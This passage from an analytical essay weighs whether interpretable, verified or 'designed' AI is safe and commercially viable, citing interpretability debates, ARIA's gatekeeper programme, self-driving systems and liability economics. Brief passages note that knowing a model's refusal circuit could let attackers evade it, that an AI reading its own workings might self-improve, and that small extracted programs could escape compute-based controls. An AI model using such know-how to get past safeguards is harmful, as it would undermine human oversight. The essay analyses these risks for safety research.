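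Laws can also bring about adoption without any gain in performance, as aviation rules do for the most critical software.

### What understanding has contributed so far

The best-known example of a capability gain from interpretability is H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language-model architecture from 2022. Its designers drew on Anthropic's research into attention heads that copy from earlier text. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with n² for a text of n tokens, while the operation H3 uses instead grows with n log n. For 100,000 tokens, n² is ten billion and n log₂ n is about 1.7 million. The practical speedup is much smaller, because each step of H3's operation takes longer and attention is only part of a model's computation.

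*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) treats the H3 architecture as evidence that the worry is real, but doubts that architectures of this kind will become the state of the art. In a reply, Chan said that no advance inspired by interpretability had persisted as models grew. That is less clear now, since Nvidia and IBM have released language models that combine attention with Mamba, a later architecture that builds on H3. But H3 also drew on older mathematical work, so it is unclear how much interpretability contributed.

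Christopher Potts of Stanford counts less formal analysis as interpretability too, and in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements". In a contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's article, Stephen Casper points out that most methods for making networks more readable make them less capable. The sparse models of Gao and colleagues, which require enormous amounts of computing power, are an extreme case.

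Interpretability may have contributed little to capabilities so far because its tools are still weak. Hobbhahn and Chan think that its value for safety and for capabilities will probably rise together. In the same article, Lucius Bushnaq suggests that safety may require understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand in C, without any training. Bushnaq expects that such insight could also lead to huge improvements, because developers found today's architectures mostly by guesswork. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn networks into code aims for close to this level of understanding, so the modest record so far is weak evidence of what would happen if the plan worked.

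### Publication, secrecy and the choice of topic

People who want to publish interpretability research freely argue that most AI progress comes from larger models and trial and error, and would continue without it. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's article adds that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so open publication should help safety more. Another, 1a3orn, compares interpretability tools to software libraries, which improve because thousands of people use and fix them. 1a3orn would accept AI progress being six months further ahead if everyone could then easily look inside their models.

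Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case whether to publish. Publishing an analysis of one more circuit is safe, and work on probes carries little risk. A fundamental insight should first go to a few trusted people, because nobody can take it back once it is on the internet. A small number of discoveries will probably account for most of the benefit and harm, so a record of harmless papers is little evidence that the next one will be harmless. Their example of such a discovery is a breakthrough on superposition, which might cut the compute transformers need by a factor of ten. If Cammarata is right that individual neurons are mostly readable already, that gain may not exist.

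Soares supports interpretability research but expects it to produce serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe. Once researchers get close to such improvements, Soares wants them to work in a private network across several organizations. Members would share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. This would slow the research and depend on many people keeping a valuable secret.

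More recent advice focuses on attackers. Barez and colleagues say that researchers should sometimes withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour. For example, someone who knows which circuit makes a model refuse dangerous requests could write requests that don't activate it. But they say this risk doesn't justify restricting interpretability research itself, since openness lets outsiders check results and find failures. The four kinds of risk they list from interpretability don't include faster AI progress.

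Researchers can also choose topics that help safety more than capabilities. Elliot Mckernon, in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), thinks it is safer to study what an AI values than how it plans, because developers could use knowledge about planning to make it plan better. Casper thinks it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's article doubts that anyone can tell in advance which topics will mainly help safety, and compares the problem to quantum mechanics, which had no separate branches for reactors and bombs.

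Vericoding does well by this standard, since a proof that a payment program is correct contains no information about how to train a better network. But proof checkers give a model instant, reliable feedback, so developers can also use vericoding tasks to train it to reason better.

Others doubt that any of this is enough without limits on AI development. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* supports building more interpretable AI, but compares doing so without worldwide limits to tending a safe campfire beside someone else's huge bonfire, and doubts that countries could enforce such limits. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023) proposes a narrower limit, a ban on laboratories using intelligent machines to automate interpretability. It argues that an AI able to read its own workings could improve itself very quickly.

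Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on this kind of automation, which researchers have already started to develop. Barez and colleagues describe AI agents that choose and run interpretability tools on other models, but report that current tools for reading a network's internals give these agents no clear advantage over questioning the model and studying its answers. Banning such automation would therefore be easier now than after the tools become valuable, but it would also rule out the only practical way to read networks with billions of weights.

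### Companies that sell interpretability

Some companies already sell interpretability as a way to build better models. In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, invites organizations that want "custom, interpretable, frontier models" to become partners. In its essay on intentional design, Goodfire expects "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning more ability from the same computing power. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, predicts that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028.

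Goodfire's published results are more modest and mostly concern unwanted behaviour, such as hallucinations, which it reduced by training with probes. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 reported that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples, and had tested fixes that kept the wider gains from training. A model that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and more useful, so it is hard to classify such work as safety or capabilities research. Goodfire says it isn't trying to build self-improving superintelligence, and that its goal is to learn from specialized scientific models.

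In February, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought leading laboratories were unlikely to buy Goodfire's training methods. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda guessed that a laboratory would pay at most about $25 million for them, because it could rediscover the work itself. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

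The two figures are not directly comparable, since an acquisition would also bring Goodfire's staff and other products. Safety may also have motivated OpenAI. Its leaders talked to Goodfire while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

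The talks are good evidence that a leading developer may want interpretability without being forced to adopt it. They also show how little control safety-minded researchers may have over who uses their methods. Mckernon warns that if these researchers leave the field, commercial researchers will continue with less caution.

### When the aim lowers total risk

A simple formula can make the disagreement clearer. Let r₀ be the risk of catastrophe without research into designed AI, r₁ the risk if developers adopt designed AI, and a the chance that they do. Let s be the risk that the research adds by speeding up AI in general. Total risk with the research is then

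a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀ + s

This is lower than r₀ if

a × (r₀ − r₁) > s

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of adoption is 30 per cent and that adoption would cut the risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 percentage points, and the research lowers total risk if faster progress adds less than that. With a 10 per cent chance of adoption, the limit on the risk added by faster progress falls to 0.6 points.

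The inputs are not independent, because a larger gain in performance makes adoption more likely and also speeds up everyone else. The next table keeps the same six-point reduction and uses invented values for the rest:

| Gain in performance | Chance of adoption | Risk removed, on average | Risk added | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points | −0.2 points |
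| Modest | 30% | 1.8 points | 1.0 points | −0.8 points |
| Large | 60% | 3.6 points | 5.0 points | +1.4 points |

With these values, a modest gain is best. Different values could make any of the rows best, but the table shows that the aim can be worth pursuing despite the dilemma. Agreed limits on development would help by making adoption more likely and by stopping careless developers from using the gains freely, which would probably reduce the points the research adds. If the limits raised the chance of adoption to 90 per cent, the research could add as much as 5.4 points and still break even.

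People disagree about every input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds it unclear how much unique, practical value mechanistic interpretability offers, which is a reason to expect a smaller reduction in risk. If adoption would cut the risk only from 10 to 9 per cent, a 30 per cent chance of adoption would justify just 0.3 percentage points of added risk.

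The dispute over publication is mainly about s, how much the research would speed up AI. Soares and Bushnaq, who are among the most cautious, also think that understanding could do a great deal for safety, but they expect it to speed up AI more than those who would publish freely do. Anyone who thinks developers would soon have found the same improvements without the research should put s close to zero, and will then support the research even if adoption is unlikely.

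Few people have tried to estimate s. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's article guessed that publication norms could change the speed of AI progress by about 10 per cent and the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, which is below the 1.8 points in the example. However, the guess concerns the interpretability of 2023, and full extraction could add much more. A better estimate would require evidence of how many months sooner developers make an advance because of interpretability, which H3 shows is hard to determine even afterwards.

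### Small programs are easy to copy

A less noticed drawback of extraction is that the resulting programs might be small, easy to copy and need little computing power to run. Many proposals for controlling AI assume that powerful systems need a lot of it. The EU's AI Act, for example, singles out models by the amount of computing used to train them, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to put provable contracts into powerful chips.

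A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's article imagines understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, well enough to rewrite it in C without its neural network. If a laboratory did the same with a language model's skill at finding security flaws, the extracted program might take up a megabyte, whereas a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. If the laboratory's data centre limited outgoing data to a gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to steal the model but less than two minutes to steal the program.

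The thief could then run the program on an old laptop whose chip has no provable contract. A regulator could still count the calculations used to train the original network, but the thief would not have to repeat them.

Nobody has extracted a program like this, and extraction does not always make a system smaller. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, were smaller than the table they replaced. Facts take up space in any program, so the danger is greatest for skills that depend more on method than on facts, which may include planning and some kinds of hacking. Developers can already train small networks to imitate large ones, so limits based on computing power would miss some capable systems even without extraction.

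A laboratory could keep a dangerous program on its own servers and let customers use it only over the internet. But outsiders could no longer read the program themselves, and a zero-knowledge proof would only partly make up for that.

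## Whether designed AI could compete

How many developers adopt designed AI depends largely on its safety tax, which is what they give up by building a system the safer way. They may have to spend more to train or run the system, accept a less capable one, or release it later than their rivals.

These disadvantages affect a business in different ways. A company pays for a proof or a training run once, so a proof that costs $1 million adds only a tenth of a cent to each use of a program that runs a billion times. Running costs recur with every use. If a network needs 100 times as much computing power, an answer that used to cost one cent costs a dollar, however many answers the company sells. Lost ability can rule out a product, since few people want a translator that gets every tenth sentence wrong. The harm from delay is the hardest to measure because it depends on how fast competitors are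 moving.

### What each method has cost so far

| Method | Extra cost to build | Extra cost to run | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with mostly zero weights (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | The same penalty | None at that price, but only in small models |
| Named concepts (Guide Labs) | A layer with 4 per cent of the weights, and labels for a trillion tokens | The same small layer | Part of a 6-point gap on benchmarks |
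| Training with probes (Goodfire) | About $3,800 to score answers | Probes alongside the model | Almost none |
| Program heads inside a network (Somani) | Some retraining | Not reported | Perplexity up from 24.7 to 25.6 |
| Verified code (Ho and colleagues) | About a week per algorithm, plus review | None, and often a gain in speed | None, given a full specification |
| Proved gatekeeper (Dalrymple) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

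These methods give developers different levels of assurance. Somani's loses a little accuracy in exchange for proofs that cover 1,280 prompts, while the proofs of Microsoft's cryptography cover every input. Goodfire's method requires few resources but provides no proof.

Verified code has the best figures but the narrowest range of uses, because each program needs a full specification. A gatekeeper could in principle make a much wider range of AI systems safe to use, but nobody knows what it would cost. Britain set up a research programme partly to find out.

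### How Britain's programme changed course

ARIA backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. In the original 2024 plan, Dalrymple set out to refute three common objections. The first was that nobody could specify safety in the real world, so one group would build proof-checking software and a language for world models. The second was that an AI that provably met such a specification could not compete, so a machine-learning team would train a controller that had proven limits on risk and still outperformed uncertified systems in simulation. The third was that nobody would use the result, so other teams would help an organization put a gatekeeper into everyday service.

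Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered £18 million for the machine-learning work as a single grant. ARIA also paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA called off the selection. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities that the team was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

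ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for applications to physical systems, though existing projects could finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper with far less risk than through a general chat service. But it concluded that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI "might not be made openly available". Customers who can already buy a powerful model directly have less reason to wait for a restricted version.

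Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof and judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It will end in 2027.

ARIA's latest call for proposals asks for security software that organizations could use, with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. ARIA still funds some of the underlying mathematics, and its *Funded projects* lists several active projects, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents.

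None of this shows that a proved system would cost too much. Because ordinary AI was improving quickly, ARIA cancelled the work that would have measured the cost, so the programme never answered the critics who said such systems could not compete. ARIA no longer aims to have everyone adopt a gatekeeper, and now favours verified components that a single company can use whatever its rivals do.

### Why a gatekeeper needed everyone to agree

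The 2024 plan includes a simple model of two competitors, such as two countries, that each choose between proved systems and an unrestricted race. Winning the race with an AI that works as intended is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The numbers show the expected value for the competitor making the choice:

| | Rival chooses proved systems | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Choose proved systems | 0.66 | 0.08 |
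| Race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.66 includes a large safety tax. Dalrymple assumed that proved systems would earn 16.9 per cent of what unrestricted AI could earn for ten years, until it was safe to lift the restrictions. At an interest rate of 5.33 per cent, the first ten years account for about 40.5 per cent of the value of all future earnings, so the total is

0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

Even after giving up a third of the value, each competitor does better with proved systems if the other also chooses them. But a competitor who chooses them alone gets almost nothing. If p is the chance that the rival will choose proved systems, choosing them is better when

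0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 57 per cent. Each side therefore needs good reason to trust the other.

The result also depends heavily on how dangerous people think the race is. Dalrymple assumed a 50 per cent chance that it would end in catastrophe. If that chance were below about a third, with the other assumptions unchanged, racing would be the better choice even against a rival who had chosen proved systems. Both sides would still be better off if both held back, but each would have an incentive to cheat.

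Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. In July, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said that the original plan was still technically feasible but no longer politically feasible, because estimates of the risk had fallen and China was trying to develop its own advanced chip-making machines. He had predicted in 2022 that the work would take five to ten years, and he now thinks it would have to be ready already to prevent dangerous superintelligence.

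This is good evidence against a strategy that works only if all the leading developers accept it, but weaker evidence about technical costs, because the earnings in the model are assumed, not measured. Self-driving cars provide actual figures for systems that compete for customers.

### How self-driving companies divide up the job

A modular driving system has separate parts that detect objects, predict where they will go and plan a path. People choose what information passes between the parts, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. An end-to-end network turns camera images into a path or steering commands, and training adjusts all of it together.

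When a self-driving car's software is divided into parts, engineers can test and repair each part separately. But the planner can't use anything missing from the list it receives, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road. An end-to-end network can learn to use that glance even if no engineer thought of it, though it may also learn drivers' bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, defends the divided approach. It says its system combines many networks with written rules, and that its driverless version has one subsystem for cameras and another for radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Amnon Shashua, the company's co-founder, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer, argued in 2016 that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training on meaningful intermediate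 steps.

In 2017 they and a colleague published a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum distance d behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at a rate a for its whole reaction time ρ and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes at B. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, then d is about 40 metres.

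A simple proof shows that the car behind will not hit the one in front if those assumptions hold. But if the front car hits a parked lorry and stops almost instantly, B is far above 8, and the car behind would need about 65 metres.

By contrast, Tesla said in 2024 that an end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its driver-assistance system. The British company Wayve also builds end-to-end networks and wants to license them to many car makers. It says its software can learn to drive in new cities without detailed maps.

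Modular and end-to-end driving systems have become more alike. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, used to rely much more on separate components. In December 2025 it described a large model that it can train end to end, but whose parts still pass each other readable descriptions of objects and roads. A separate onboard system checks each path before the car follows it. Tesla has said that its network also produces outputs people can inspect, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. Nvidia's software for Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional driving system, which serves as a safeguard.

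Learned networks have therefore taken over most of the driving, while several companies have kept readable intermediate outputs and independent checks. The car industry's safety standard encourages this arrangement by letting developers assign the strictest requirements to a simple safety monitor.

### Waymo's record and what it can show

Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March. It reported 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. The reduction was 47 crashes, according to Waymo's online safety data, which implies that its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 50.

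By September, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Waymo put the reduction at 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, these figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026.

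These are Waymo's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

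Crash counts can mislead as the fleet grows. The number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled, but Enrico notes in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) that the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. The data are also too sparse to measure the death rate precisely. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three in 271 million miles.

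Waymo now adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, its busiest month there. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half its miles carried no passenger, so safe driving alone does not make the service profitable.

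Tesla's figures don't allow a fair comparison. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees monitoring from inside the cars, and began running some cars without them in January 2026. But its software has covered most of its distance with a driver ready to take over. Wayve has far less driverless experience than Waymo. Mobileye's technology is in well over 100 million cars, but nearly all of them use it to assist a driver.

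Waymo's success shows that a company can keep readable interfaces and a separate safety check and still lead its market. These features may not have caused its low crash rate, though, because Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and remote staff can advise them. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. One drawback of this approach has been slow expansion, given that Waymo began as a Google project in 2009.

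The comparison offers less support for the stronger forms of designed AI. Waymo's main networks are neither interpretable nor verified in the strict senses, and its safety case relies heavily on statistics. Customers and regulators accepted that evidence without asking for a proof. Waymo's cars drive 50 million miles a quarter and don't face an adversary on most journeys, so the statistics are informative enough that a proof of the whole system might add little commercial value.

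### The bitter lesson and the cost of computing

Tesla's deletion of hand-written code fits a pattern that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later limits progress. General methods that can use more computing power eventually overtake these systems. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

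The argument depends on computing power getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, and hand-built knowledge cuts the computing a developer needs by a factor of ten, a rival without that knowledge could match the system for the same money in less than seven years, because a tenfold price drop takes about 3.3 halvings. The rival then moves ahead if the hand-built system cannot use the extra computing power.

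Cheaper computing does not remove the safety tax on sparse networks either. At the same rate, and with a hundredfold penalty, developers could afford a sparse version of today's ordinary model in about 13 years. By then, rivals who trained ordinary models would have 100 times as much computing power as today for the same money.

Sutton's lesson is a strong argument against asking people to write down everything an AI should know, but a weaker one against asking an AI to produce something people can check. Sutton credits search as well as learning, and Deep Blue, the designed program that beat Kasparov, won largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. Searching for a proof also benefits from more computing power.

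Dalrymple accepted this lesson in the 2024 plan. Following Sutton, people would build "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity" rather than list every kind of thing in the world themselves. AI would draft the detailed models, and people would audit them. But the auditors would still have to understand the models, and a model of a complicated environment may be accurate only because it contains far more detail than they can check.

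Chess programs show how hand-written and learned parts can work together. Stockfish, one of the strongest, relied for years on hand-written rules to judge positions. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network for that job, and by 2024 they had deleted the old rules because the network judged positions better. People still write and improve the readable code that searches through possible moves.

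### Whether AI labour makes design cheap

Supporters of designed AI can also answer Sutton that careful design may soon need much less human labour, its main expense. The proof of the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years, whereas AI agents finished the much longer Signal proofs in four weeks. The two projects proved different things, but the trend favours methods that need a lot of code and proof.

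The savings are limited by the work that people still have to do. Let r be the share of the original work that needs people, such as reviewing specifications, and suppose that AI makes everything else k times cheaper. The new cost, as a share of the old one, is

r + (1 − r) / k

If review makes up 10 per cent of the cost and AI makes the rest 100 times cheaper, the total falls to about 11 per cent of the original. Making the rest a million times cheaper would only reduce it to about 10 per cent. This is why ARIA is paying for better ways to review specifications as well as tools that produce proofs.

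Developers of conventional networks can use cheap AI labour too. If the agents that verify programs also help train more capable networks, designed AI becomes cheaper to build but may not catch up. The gap closes only where AI speeds up design and proof more than it speeds up ordinary development. That seems likely for security software, where proof was the main expense, and less likely for conversation, which has no full specification.

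### Readable models for tables of data

People may not need a large network for some decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that readable models often predict as well as opaque ones. Her claim applies mainly to structured data, which means tables with clearly defined columns, such as age or blood pressure.

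One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. A computer searched for the best short list of rules and found one that says "yes" for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

The rules predict "no" for everyone else. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts that may draw on more than 130 factors. Anyone can also see that the rules treat young men differently, and can object to that.

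Rudin's explanation is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible when chance or missing information limits every model's accuracy. If no model can predict more than 70 per cent of outcomes from a table's columns, a complex model can't do much better than a good simple one.

Rudin's claim does not hold for every table. On many prediction problems, the most accurate methods combine hundreds of decision trees, which no one can read as a whole. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) that a neural network did better still on tables with up to 10,000 rows. Rudin's argument also does not carry over easily to images or language, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. But it shifts the burden of proof. A bank that wants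 to use an opaque model for loans should first show that it predicts better than the best readable one, and that the improvement justifies the loss of scrutiny.

### When designed AI is good business

Designed AI has its clearest advantage where customers can state exactly what they want. On *The Cognitive Revolution*, Dalrymple guessed that tasks that can be specified this exactly account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. In an economy the size of America's, roughly $30 trillion, that would be $1.5 trillion to $3.6 trillion a year.

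This estimate covers only problems with a single correct answer, so that an untrusted AI can't hide anything in its choice of answer. A specification for a face mask might limit its cost and weight, require it to filter well, and then add about 50 tie-breakers, such as choosing the smoothest shape. The AI would have to prove that its design was better than every other by these criteria. Dalrymple didn't explain how he reached the estimate, and it concerns what would be possible with enough time, so it is at most a rough guide to the size of the market.

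Legal liability can make a safer system worthwhile even if customers don't ask for it. Suppose that a failure would cause damage L, that verification lowers its probability by d, and that the developer has to pay a share s of any damage. Verification then pays for itself if

cost of verification < s × d × L

If a flaw would cause $200 million of damage and verification lowers its probability by one percentage point, the expected benefit to society is $2 million. A developer who pays for all the damage would spend $500,000 on a proof, but one who pays for only a tenth of it would not, because the proof would save them only $200,000.

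Software licences often exclude most liability, which keeps s low. A new EU directive will raise s for some products sold after 9 December 2026 by holding software makers liable for certain injuries and property damage without proof of negligence. But the directive protects individuals, not companies that lose money, so it gives much less incentive to verify business software.

Certification can have a stronger effect, because a cheaper system has no commercial advantage if nobody may sell it. Aviation already requires certification for the most critical software. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that companies would have to make advanced AI systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to levels people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they will not do so without regulation.

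### How much time a slowdown could buy

A company that fears losing a race may reject a method that would delay it even modestly, so an agreement to slow down could change which methods are practical. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

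Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A delay by one company may achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

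A ninety-day wait would be long enough for about three projects like the Signal verification, one after another. Developers could use it to prove that the software around a new model restricts the model's access to networks and files. The wait would be too short to build and test detailed world models, and Dalrymple expects the first useful tools for that work only at the end of 2027. Ninety days is also a small fraction of the ten years he assumed in the 2024 plan.

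The trust an agreement creates could matter more than the extra time it provides. In Dalrymple's model, each side should choose proved systems only if it is at least 57 per cent confident that the other will too. Inspections, or reliable reports from AI chips about what they are running, could raise that confidence. If people think the race is only slightly dangerous, though, the agreement would also need penalties to deter cheating.

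Dalrymple no longer expects the United States and China to agree to slow down, unless a serious accident changes their minds. He thinks they could still agree to offer the most capable models only to approved organizations, because both could keep competing. Such an agreement would give developers little extra time, but it could restore some of the demand for gatekeepers that ARIA thought had disappeared. An organization without direct access to a powerful model would have a reason to accept one that acts only within proven limits.
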